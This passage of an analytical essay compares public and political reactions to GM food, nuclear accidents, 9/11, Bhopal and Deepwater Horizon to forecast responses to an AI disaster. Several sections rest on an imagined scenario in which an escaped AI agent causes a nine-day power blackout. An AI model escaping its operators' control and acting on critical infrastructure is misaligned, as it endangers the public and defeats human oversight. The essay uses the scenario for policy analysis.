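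The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers little, because the food mostly looked, tasted and cost the same. Gaskell compared seven uses of biotechnology and found that support fell as perceived usefulness fell. Most Europeans accepted GM bacteria that make medicines such as insulin, even when they saw risks. Between 1996 and 1999, opponents of those medicines rose only from 9% to 13% of the people with consistent views. A general loss of trust in scientists and regulators should have reduced support for the medicines more than that.

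Without labels, shoppers couldn't choose to avoid GM food, and this added to the opposition. Gaskell considered the lack of choice the public's main concern about GM food, ahead of the environmental dangers that some activists emphasised. The purée's good sales fit that view, but it was both labelled and cheap, so we can't tell how much the label helped.

Few Europeans would lose money from a ban. Just Food, summarising a paper by Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, reports that European biotechnology companies employed about 39,000 people in 1996–97, compared with 153,000 in the United States. Much of the new soya and maize came from American farmers, and their European competitors had no reason to defend it. Spain, where GM maize helped farmers against a destructive moth, grew more of it than any other EU country and was among the more supportive countries. The European Commission found the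 same link between cultivation and support in other countries, but can't say which came first.

Some of the opposition also predated the announcement about BSE. The EU had put GM organisms under a special approval system in 1990. American participants in the ratings studies had rated DNA technology high on unknown risk and moderately high on dread risk before any GM crop reached a European shop. Austrians were already hostile in 1996, five years before their country found its first case of BSE.

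BSE probably made Europeans more likely to doubt official assurances about GM food, which is consistent with the sharp fall in British support by 1999. But people also turned against GM food in places without BSE, and new outbreaks did not consistently increase opposition. BSE therefore seems much more likely to have sped up the rejection of GM food than to have been its only cause.

### The same crops in the United States

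American farmers planted GM crops quickly, and shoppers mostly ignored them. By about 2000, GM seed made up over half of American soya, a quarter of maize and more than 70% of cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Lynch and Vogel saw little evidence of a broad consumer backlash, and noted that the United States had no scandal comparable to BSE.

The United States had a GM scandal in September 2000, when campaigners found traces of StarLink maize in taco shells. Regulators had approved this GM maize only as animal feed because it might cause allergies. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but American farmers kept expanding their GM crops.

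Comparing the United States with Europe can't isolate the effect of BSE, because the two differed in many other ways. American regulators had decided in 1992 that most GM food needed no special label, so many people ate it without knowing. The United States also had a larger biotechnology industry, and its farmers profited directly from the seeds. Gaskell adds that American rules were in place before the crops spread, whereas Europeans were still arguing about theirs when the imports arrived. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* instead emphasises recent political changes that had made European regulators more cautious about risk.

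American companies could still ban GM ingredients from their own products. McDonald's stopped buying GM potatoes around 2000, and Monsanto soon stopped selling them, because farmers had little reason to grow potatoes that the largest buyers wouldn't take. A minority of worried customers can therefore drive a product off the market even in a country where most people accept the technology.

### The law thirty years later

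The EU eventually loosened its rules because of gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the older GM law covered many edited plants. The European Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. They will apply from July 2028.

The European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) will exempt gene-edited plants from the GM rules if they could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The GM rules will still cover more heavily altered plants and any plant with genes from a species it could not interbreed with. They will also still cover plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, which were the main traits of the GM crops that Europeans rejected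 in the 1990s.

Europeans had made a similar distinction years earlier. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55% of respondents supported apples with a disease-resistance gene from wild apples, while 33% supported apples with one from another species, such as a bacterium. Interviewers told respondents that both kinds of apple would need less pesticide.

The dispute has not ended. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the 2026 law a landmark decision. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The law keeps edited plants out of organic farming, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

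Most Europeans now seem to think little about the subject. *Food safety in the EU* (2025), a survey of 26,370 people for the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), found that only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology when interviewers asked what worried them about food. Given a list, 39% chose pesticide residues as a main concern, 25% chose GM ingredients, and only 9% chose gene editing and other new biotechnology. But people could choose only topics they had heard of, and just 37% had heard of those new techniques, so some of the lack of concern may be due to lack of awareness.

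None of these questions repeats the one from 1996, so they can't be used to measure how much of the change in opinion lasted. The legal record is clearer. The moratorium on approvals lasted about six years, but strict rules for the original kind of GM crop were still in force in 2026, after public attention to the subject had mostly faded. As with the nuclear phase-outs, how long a restriction has lasted is a poor guide to how angry people still are.

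### Would distrust spread between AI systems?

Beef and GM soya had little in common except that both were food, both carried a risk that shoppers couldn't see, and governments vouched for both. AI products are much more alike. A few companies make most of the leading models, and many products run on the same model. So after the imagined blackout, distrust should spread from the escaped agent to other companies' agents more easily than it spread from beef to soya.

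False reassurance, such as the company's initial claim that foreign hackers were to blame, would probably help distrust spread. People might then doubt every AI company that says its agents are under control, even one that has been honest.

GM food, though, was unusually easy to give up. Hardly any Europeans had chosen it, whereas more than a billion people use AI, and many know what they would lose without it. For those people, AI may be closer to GM insulin than to GM soya. Europeans judged each use of genetic engineering partly by its benefits, so the public might keep using chatbots and medical AI while rejecting AI agents with access to the power grid. AI features that companies add to products without asking, and that users can't switch off, look most like the GM soya of 1996.

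Hospitals, schools and insurers could act like the supermarkets and drop an AI supplier long before Congress passed a law. But dropping a useful product can also drive customers away. If 3% of a bank's customers would leave to avoid AI and 10% would leave because service without it was slower, the bank would keep using AI, though it might well switch to a different supplier.

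## Elections and new parties after technology disasters

Voters who dislike a technology have to wait for an election, and then they can choose only among the parties on the ballot. Shoppers who disliked GM soya could act sooner, because they could stop buying it as soon as a supermarket offered an alternative.

According to the theory of issue ownership, which the political scientist John Petrocik helped develop, voters trust one party more than the others on a given issue. That party gains support when the issue gets more attention and can lose it again when attention moves on. Realignment, in which large groups of voters change party and keep voting the new way for years, is rarer and lasts longer. V. O. Key described elections that produce such a shift in his 1955 theory of "critical elections". A single election after an accident can't show which of these changes has happened.

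### Green votes before and after the accidents

Three Mile Island helped the West German Greens when they were barely a party. According to Inside Story, they won 3.2% in the European election of June 1979, which was too little for a seat but brought in funding for a national organisation. Later that year they won 5.1% of the vote in Bremen and their first seats in a state parliament.

The table shows the Greens' share of the vote in later elections.

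| Election | Time since accident | Election before | This election | Election after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1987 | Chernobyl, 9 months | 5.6% | 8.3% | 4.8% (western states) |
| Sweden, 1988 | Chernobyl, 29 months | 1.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2011 | Fukushima, 16 days | 11.7% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| Rhineland-Palatinate, 2011 | Fukushima, 16 days | 4.6% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Switzerland, 2011 | Fukushima, 7 months | 9.6% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
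| Germany, 2013 | Fukushima, 30 months | 10.7% | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Within weeks of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the West German Greens made the immediate closure of all nuclear plants their main election demand, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Chernobyl encourages anti-N groups*. TIME's *Energy and Now, the Political Fallout* reported that this demand seemed to suit the public mood. When Lower Saxony voted seven weeks after the accident, the Greens rose only from 6.5% to 7.1%, while the Social Democrats, who wanted a gradual phase-out, rose from 36.5% to 42.1%. Hulsberg notes in *After the West German Elections* that the centre-right government there survived by just 30,000 votes.

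By the federal election in January 1987, the Social Democrats had lost support, and the national government stayed in power. The Greens gained 2.7 points. Smith (1987), in *Environmental disorder boosts support for West German Green party*, reported that Chernobyl had helped them, as had a chemical fire in November 1986 that sent insecticides into the Rhine. In the 1990 election, which was dominated by reunification, the Greens lost all their seats in the west.

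The Swedish Greens, founded after the 1980 referendum, entered parliament in 1988 as its first new party in about 70 years. Voters that summer were worried about dying seals along the coast and spreading toxic algae as well as Chernobyl, so the vote was about the environment in general. The Centre Party did not benefit from its long opposition to nuclear power. It had let new reactors start up while it led the government, and may have lost credibility on the issue as a result. The Greens fell below the 4% threshold for seats in 1991 and returned to parliament in 1994.

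The most dramatic case is Baden-Württemberg, a rich state in south-western Germany that the Christian Democrats had governed for 58 years. In the election of 27 March 2011 they remained the largest party, with 39.0% of the vote, but they and their liberal partners lost their majority. Winfried Kretschmann then became the first Green to lead a German state. AICGS's *A Green Future?* (2011) names Fukushima as the immediate reason.

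The Greens' jump from 11.7% to 24.2% still overstates the accident's effect, because the earlier figure is from 2006. Some polls already had the party above 25% in autumn 2010, during protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart. Its support had slipped by the following spring, so Fukushima may mostly have brought back voters it had recently won and lost. Turnout also rose from 53% to 66%. Relatively few Green voters came directly from the governing parties. A survey cited by OSW (2011) estimated that 87,000 came from the Christian Democrats and 61,000 from the liberals, out of about 1.2 million.

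Rhineland-Palatinate voted on the same day as neighboring Baden-Württemberg, and the Greens more than tripled their share there. Five years later they had lost about 94% of that gain, while in Baden-Württemberg they had grown further under a popular premier. The Fukushima accident helped the Greens into government in both states, but it can't explain why their later results differed so much. Nationally, some polls put the Greens above 25% in spring 2011, but they won only 8.4% in the 2013 federal election.

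### Isolating the accident's effect

Vote totals reflect an accident along with everything else that happened between two elections. In *The Political Fallout of Chernobyl*, Koenig (2015) tried to separate the accident's effect from other influences, using data from 301 West German counties and 11 elections over almost 40 years. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in vote share in counties near a nuclear plant with the change in counties farther away. If, for example, the Greens rose from 5% to 9% near plants and from 5% to 7% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be the extra 2 points near plants.

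Koenig found that the Greens gained more near nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and that the difference lasted. The conservatives, who supported nuclear power, also gained more there. People near a plant had more to fear from it but also more to lose if it closed, so the accident seems to have pushed some towards the Greens and others towards the conservatives. The conservative gain was larger in counties with no state election soon after the accident, which Koenig attributes to voters having had more time to think.

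The design can't measure a change that happened everywhere. In the invented example, the calculation leaves out the 2 points the Greens gained far from plants, although Chernobyl may have caused them too. Surveys after Fukushima suggest that nationwide effects vary by country. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived near reactors.

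*Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) examines what would have happened if Angela Merkel had kept supporting nuclear power after Fukushima. Respondents to a series of German surveys placed themselves and the parties on a scale from −5 (shut all plants immediately) to +5 (build more). Supporters of Merkel's Christian Democrats moved from +1.46 in mid-2010 to −1.34 in March 2011, more than any other party's supporters did.

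Meyer and Schoen estimated how strongly the distance between a voter and a party on this scale affected voting intentions. They then recalculated those intentions as though people still placed the parties where they had in 2010. In the May–June survey, this recalculation lowered the probability that a Christian Democrat supporter would vote for the party from 84.7% to 75.3%. Across three surveys, the party would have lost between 9 and 14 points, and the Greens would have gained about 4 of them.

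Meyer and Schoen translate this into 1 to 2% of all vote intentions. But about a fifth of their respondents were Christian Democrat supporters, which would make the figure closer to 2 or 3%. Both estimates are probably too low, because the opposition would have campaigned much harder on nuclear power if the government had defended it.

Merkel's reversal kept her party's existing voters but did not attract new ones. In May 2011, 60% of the party's supporters thought the change was sincere, compared with about 12% of opposition supporters. The reversal also came too late to help her party in Baden-Württemberg, where the premier, Stefan Mappus, had been one of the most outspoken defenders of nuclear power.

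### When a new party can benefit

The number of seats a new party wins depends on the voting system as well as its share of the vote. Under proportional representation, which Germany and Sweden use with a minimum threshold, 8% of the vote brings roughly 8% of the seats. In Britain's 1989 European election, held in single-member districts, the Greens won about 15% of the vote but no seats. Proportional systems also give small parties bargaining power. The German Greens won only 6.7% in 1998, but the Social Democrats needed them to form a majority coalition. According to an interview in Clean Energy Wire, Chernobyl first became an argument for a nuclear exit within the federal government under that coalition.

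To benefit from an accident, a party also has to exist before it happens. Japan held its first general election after Fukushima in December 2012, only weeks after the formation of a party that promised to phase out nuclear power. Sitting members of parliament joined the new party, giving it 61 seats, but it kept only 9. The pro-nuclear Liberal Democrats, who had built up the nuclear industry over decades, won a landslide even though the public had turned sharply against nuclear power. Most seats in the chamber were in single-member districts, which favor large parties, and voters were also angry with the governing party about taxes and the economy.

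The political scientist Bonnie Meguid argues that a small party loses support when a large one adopts its demand, and gains support when a large one campaigns against it. Both German cases partly fit this argument. The Social Democrats' move towards a nuclear phase-out may have limited support for the Greens in 1986, and Merkel's may have done so in 2013. The Swiss government also adopted a phase-out, and the Greens there lost support, while the more centrist Green Liberals rose from 1.4% to 5.4% of the vote. The political scientist Georg Lutz told Swissinfo that regional factors mattered more in Swiss elections than Fukushima did, and that voters knew they would have a separate say on policy.

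### Why American parties absorb new issues

American election rules make it very hard for a new party to benefit from a disaster. Each member of the House of Representatives represents one district, and the candidate with the most votes there wins. A party with 12% of the vote in every district would win about 52 of the 435 seats under proportional representation, but none under the American system. Its supporters might also split the vote and help elect the candidate they like least. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the environmentalist Barry Commoner ran for president for the new Citizens Party, which opposed nuclear power, and won 0.3% of the vote.

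Winning a seat through a primary, in which voters choose a party's candidate, can take far fewer votes than winning it with a new party. In a safe district with 500,000 eligible voters, 50,000 might vote in the dominant party's primary. In a two-way race, 25,001 people, or 5% of eligible voters, could then choose the next member of Congress. If 300,000 people voted in the general election, 25,001 votes would give a new party about 8% and no seat.

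American campaigners against alcohol formed their own party and also put pressure on the existing ones. The Prohibition Party never won much more than 2% of the presidential vote. The Anti-Saloon League backed sympathetic Republicans and Democrats and threatened the others with defeat, and the country adopted a constitutional ban in 1919. An American movement against AI would have good reason to copy the League.

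As of late 2026, no party founded to oppose AI appears to have won a seat in a national parliament. Japan's Team Mirai did win seats by focusing on AI, but it was founded by an AI engineer and wants the government to use more technology.

### Why AI had not divided voters by 2024

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied why politicians had mostly ignored AI. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of automation and AI, while a control group read nothing.

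In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The pessimistic petition was chosen by 17%, the balanced one by 16% and the optimistic one by 12%.

The pessimistic statement raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition online. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Optimists, for example, became more worried about jobs after reading a pessimistic statement. A politician would have found little in these results to help mobilize one side, and the results were similar in all three countries.

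The pessimistic message did not reduce mobilization, so the paper's subtitle, which claims that politicizing AI does, is too broad. The statements were about jobs and wages, not deaths, and their effect on policy views had disappeared when Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later. Reading three paragraphs is also very different from living through nine days without power. Still, the experiment suggests that a disaster could increase demand for regulation without persuading many more people to act on it.

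### The midterms of November 2026

Two years later AI was a campaign issue, mainly because of data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. They chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts.

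Those results show that people will vote to stop AI companies from building something nearby, but they are weak evidence of how much people fear AI itself. Opponents worried about electricity, water, noise and land, and measures reach the ballot mostly where local groups have already organised.

Democrats campaigned against data centres in several states. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how, in Texas, Gina Hinojosa demanded a moratorium on data centres and won the governorship, and James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end their sales tax exemption. Democrats also won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits opposition to data centres for Democratic wins in key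 races.

It is hard to know how much the issue of data centres helped Democrats. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since 1945, so Democrats could have expected gains anyway.

Campaign money is also hard to interpret. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races. Most of it came from two networks. Leading the Future, funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

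The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally.

The most Leading the Future spent on a candidate in a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But in the closest races, most Republicans lost whether their money came from Leading the Future's side or Public First's, which suggests that the losses reflected a bad year for Republicans more than voters' views on AI policy.

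*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI spending together and reports that, by the morning after the election, the side these groups backed had lost nine of twelve competitive races. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, including $64 million spent in Ohio to stop Brown. AI groups had mostly avoided competitive races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a late October analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The midterms therefore show that AI money could not save some unpopular candidates, but they are a weak test of how much voters cared about AI.

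Republicans and Democrats were already divided on data centres. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The parties were more mixed on AI as a whole. Senators as far apart as Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, agree that AI could be dangerous but disagree about the remedy. Cruz has promoted light regulation so that the United States stays ahead of China, while Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres.

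### Ten months from blackout to election

Some states hold their primaries in early March, just after investigators would have blamed the agent for the imagined blackout, so voters there would choose candidates while still angry. The deadline to enter those races would already have passed, so the disaster would benefit candidates already running who could quickly call for a moratorium. In states with summer primaries, the disaster could still prompt a challenger to run.

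By November the effect on votes would probably be small. If 2% of voters switched from one major party to the other, the margin between them would change by 4 points, which would change the result only in close races. But close races can decide who controls Congress. In 2024 the Republican majority in the House depended on about 7,000 votes across three districts.

The effect on the election would depend heavily on the president's response. A president who defended the AI industry would give the opposition an issue to campaign on for ten months. One who suspended the most powerful models within days, as Merkel suspended the extension for old reactors, might keep most of his supporters without winning over anyone else's. Both parties might then claim to be tough on AI, and the disaster could have little effect on the election result even if it changed the law.

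## How dependence on a technology limits the reaction

Records of travel and energy use can show whether people stop using a technology that has frightened them, which polls and elections can't. But people may keep using a technology they fear when they have no good alternative, so continued use doesn't show that they are unafraid.

### Air travel after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed four American airliners, killing about 3,000 people. The government grounded commercial flights for two and a half days, and many people stayed away from airports for much longer. Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, tried to separate the brief panic from any lasting loss, using monthly data on domestic flights up to November 2003. They allowed for the season, unemployment, fuel prices, the Iraq War and the SARS epidemic, and then split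 the remaining fall into a part that fades and a part that stays. Leaving out September itself, the result is approximately:

change in log demand = −0.134 ÷ *t*² − 0.074

Here *t* is 1 in October 2001, 2 in November and so on. In October the two parts add up to −0.208, a fall of about 19%. By January the fading part was below 1%, but the other part, roughly a third of October's fall, showed no sign of shrinking nearly two years later.

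Seasonally adjusted passenger numbers returned to their August 2001 level in March 2004, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Twenty Years Later, How Does Post-9/11 Air Travel Compare* (2021). Air travel had been growing before the September 11 attacks and would probably have grown further, so this was not a full recovery. The bureau's earlier *Airline Travel Since 9/11* (2005) reported that fares had also fallen, so airlines were attracting some of those passengers with cheaper tickets.

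People mostly gave up the flights they could easily replace. Between the years ending in June 2001 and June 2003, passenger numbers fell by 26% on trips of under 250 miles, 17% on trips of 250 to 500 miles, and only about 1% on trips of over 2,000 miles. Fear explains only part of this pattern, because new security checks also made flying slower and less convenient, which matters most on short trips. Ito and Lee could not separate the effect of this inconvenience from the effect of fear.

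The hijackings made people wary of flying in general, but the same study found that ordinary fatal crashes had almost no effect on total demand, perhaps because passengers switched airlines. An AI accident that people blame on one careless company might likewise send customers to its competitors.

Some people who stopped flying after the September 11 attacks drove instead, and driving is more dangerous. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that the switch killed about 1,595 people in the 12 months from October 2001, six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. He compared fatal road crashes in each month with the average for 1996 to 2000, adjusted for a slight rise earlier in 2001. Traffic grew fastest on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys. Both traffic and deaths returned to normal after a year.

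*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the main criticism. Su and colleagues pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1970, so similar growth in late 2001 was not unusual. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast and suggested that stress had made people there drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with state-by-state figures showing that driving had increased most where people had more highways and cars, and that deaths had increased where driving had, including in states far from New York.

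*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* objects that Gigerenzer's design could not test his explanation, because national totals don't show whether the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for trends, weather and road conditions and still found 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, about three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period. Some people probably died because they avoided flying, but the number is very uncertain.

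Londoners reacted more mildly after bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus in July 2005. Ayton and colleagues found that people made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected up to the following March, while cycling on the main roads rose by 10.6%. In Madrid, where bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in March 2004, train travel fell for only two months and driving did not increase.

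### New rules for chemical plants after Bhopal

The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 killed about as many people as the September 11 attacks, or more, but no large country gave up its chemical industry because of it. India passed a general environmental protection law in 1986 and tightened its factory rules the next year. In the United States, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a leak in August 1985, and Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *More on EPCRA* describes the act as a response to Bhopal.

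The act makes businesses tell state and local governments which hazardous chemicals they store and where. Certain factories must also report the toxic chemicals they release each year, and the EPA publishes the figures, as *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* explains. More than 19,000 factories filed over 74,000 reports for 1987, the first year, according to EPA (2015). But the act does not limit which chemicals a plant may store, use or release, according to the encyclopedia article *Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know Act*. A later rule made plants that handle certain hazardous substances plan how to prevent accidents, according to Coming Clean's *EPA Must Strengthen Protections for Citizens* (2021).

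Several things probably kept the response this narrow. The chemical industry makes medicines, fertilisers, plastics and thousands of other products, so nobody could replace it as a whole. Union Carbide's plant had been badly run, which suggested that better-run plants would be safe enough. American unions and community groups had spent a decade demanding information about local chemicals, so legislators had a moderate proposal ready. The victims were also far away from Americans.

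Dependence on the chemical industry as a whole can't explain why Congress did not ban particular chemicals. The West Virginia plant kept making methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal, for about 25 years after the leak. Politics and the interests of that one plant explain the lack of a ban better than any need for the gas.

### Local interests after the Deepwater Horizon spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for about three months. The federal government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf but lifted the moratorium in October. In Pew polls, support for more offshore drilling fell from 63% in February 2010 to 44% in June, then rose to 57% by March 2011 and 65% by March 2012. This means 32% of the drop remained nine months after the June poll, and none remained after 21 months.

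People whose local economy depended on oil reacted differently to the spill. Latré and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bishop, which used surveys of the same people before and after it. Before the spill, people in counties with an offshore oil industry held much the same views on drilling as everyone else. Afterwards, they supported drilling more than people elsewhere did. The spill seems to have reminded them how much they would lose if drilling stopped.

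The evidence on national dependence is weaker, since studies of Fukushima had conflicting results on whether opinion changed less in countries that used nuclear power. Perhaps people respond more to jobs in their own town than to their country's electricity supply. If so, an AI disaster could make people in San Francisco or Seattle, where many work in technology, defend the industry more strongly while the rest of the country turned against it.

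### Japan's reactors from shutdown to restart

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. After it, they stopped one after another for routine inspections, and national and local authorities were reluctant to let them restart, though parliament never banned them. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer because the government feared blackouts around Osaka, but they stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

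Japan made up for the lost nuclear power by burning more imported gas, oil and coal and by using less electricity. This was expensive, and by 2014 households were paying about a quarter more for electricity than in 2010. Meanwhile a new regulator wrote stricter safety rules, and in August 2015 the first reactor restarted under them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up fuel prices, and the Japanese government began to support nuclear power more openly. In 2025 it dropped its 2014 promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In early 2026 TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) links the restart to high demand for electricity during a global oil crisis and reports that the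 prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants more reactors to follow.

Fifteen Japanese reactors had restarted since the Fukushima accident, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Japan's nuclear output reached 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, about a third of its level before the accident, and Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) forecasts only 123 for 2035. Storage for spent fuel is nearly 80% full. Paraskova's *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (2026) reports that TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in November 2026 because of a construction problem.

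Japan could replace nuclear power with more expensive electricity from other sources. Its dependence on nuclear power was therefore too weak to prevent the shutdown, but the extra cost gave every government a reason to restart reactors, even while much of the public still opposed them.

### Why people and governments keep what they fear

Economists would explain the pattern in air travel by comparing flying with the next best option. Suppose fear and airport queues deter a traveller as much as a $90 fare increase would. If flying is otherwise worth $60 more to her than driving on a 200-mile trip, and $500 more on a 2,500-mile trip, she will drive the short distance and fly the long one, even though she is equally afraid of flying in both cases. We can therefore infer little about her fear from her choice unless we also know her alternatives.

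A company that could be ruined by restrictions on a technology will hire lobbyists and lawyers to fight them, while the millions of people who would each be slightly safer mostly won't organise to support them. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, oil service companies sued over the government's halt on deepwater drilling, and a judge blocked the first version within weeks. GM food had few such defenders in Europe.

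Habit keeps people using something without reconsidering it. This would explain why Madrid's passengers returned so quickly, but so would the lack of another convenient way to get to work, and these studies can't separate the two explanations. A long interruption can also form new habits, which might be why some of the Americans who did not go back to flying short distances stayed away.

Rivalry with other states affects governments much more than users, since hardly anyone keeps using a chatbot to help their country compete with China. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and caused an international outcry. Nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they continued testing underground and kept building bombs. The treaty dealt with the fallout, which frightened the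 public most, and barely slowed the arms race. Still, it shows that rivals can agree on limits when each expects the other to keep to them.

### When dependence only delays a ban

Dependence on a technology is more likely to delay a ban than to prevent one if people can build a replacement in time. Germany expanded wind and solar power before it closed its last nuclear reactors. But Sweden abandoned its nuclear phase-out, and France, which got most of its electricity from reactors, never adopted one.

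A long delay before a ban takes effect can prevent it, because the public may change its mind. If the initial shift in opinion halved every three years, which is slower than in most of the polls after nuclear accidents, about a tenth of it would remain after ten years. A ban on AI that gave companies ten years to find replacements would need a new reason to survive, such as another disaster or a political party that had adopted the ban as policy.

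Dependence on AI is increasing, whereas Germany's dependence on nuclear power was falling by 2011. Each year of delay would make a ban on using AI more expensive.

### Current dependence on AI

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports surveys of about 5,000 American adults in late 2024 and again in the summer of 2026.

| Share of Americans who … | Late 2024 | Summer 2026 |
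|---|---|---|
| have used a major AI tool | 50% | 72% |
| use AI for personal purposes | 45% | 68% |
| use AI for work (employed adults) | 32% | 44% |

In 2026, 27% of adults used AI every day, and 31% of employed adults said their job required it. Those workers would number roughly 50 million, and they could not stop using AI after a disaster without their employer's agreement.

Growing hostility to AI had not reduced its use. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. These surveys rely on people's own reports of what they do, which are less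 reliable than passenger counts, and none of these users had yet lived through a disaster caused by AI.

Many personal uses of AI would be easy to give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, 28% to write something and 24% to create images. People could do much of that with search engines, help from colleagues and a little more effort. Medical advice, which 20% had sought from AI, might be harder to replace for people who can't afford a doctor, and the 5% who used AI for companionship might miss it most.

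Figures for infrastructure are scarcer. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. These figures are probably different now that AI agents can do much longer tasks. The most important factor in an emergency is whether people can still do the work. After the imagined blackout, a power company could disconnect its AI agents the same day if it still employed engineers who knew how to balance the grid by hand. If it had dismissed those engineers, it might have to keep using AI agents even though the public now feared them.

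Investors and suppliers depend on AI too. In May 2026 investors were still putting large sums into AI companies despite public hostility, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*, although SpaceX had warned its investors that governments might restrict or prohibit AI. Samsung has profited greatly from demand for AI chips, and its revenue last year equaled more than 12% of South Korea's GDP. Governments with that much at stake would probably resist a worldwide ban.

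### Banning use and halting development

A ban on using AI would affect most adults and many employers at once, so it looks politically very difficult. But people have only recently come to depend on AI. Chatbots became popular only after late 2022, and more than a fifth of American adults first tried an AI tool between the two Rutgers surveys. Most people still remember how to do their jobs without it. In ten years fewer will, because many workers will never have learned how.

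A halt to development is a much easier demand than a shutdown of existing models. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal parameters over weeks or months on thousands of chips. Customers can then keep using the finished model whether or not anyone trains a successor. A government could therefore forbid the training of more powerful models without switching off any chatbot. Service might become faster or cheaper for a while, because companies could use the idle training chips to run existing models.

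Each kind of dependence would protect AI differently under the two policies. The ratings in this table are judgments, not measurements.

| Source of resistance | To a ban on use | To a halt in training |
|---|---|---|
| No good substitute | Strong in some jobs, weak in many homes | Weak |
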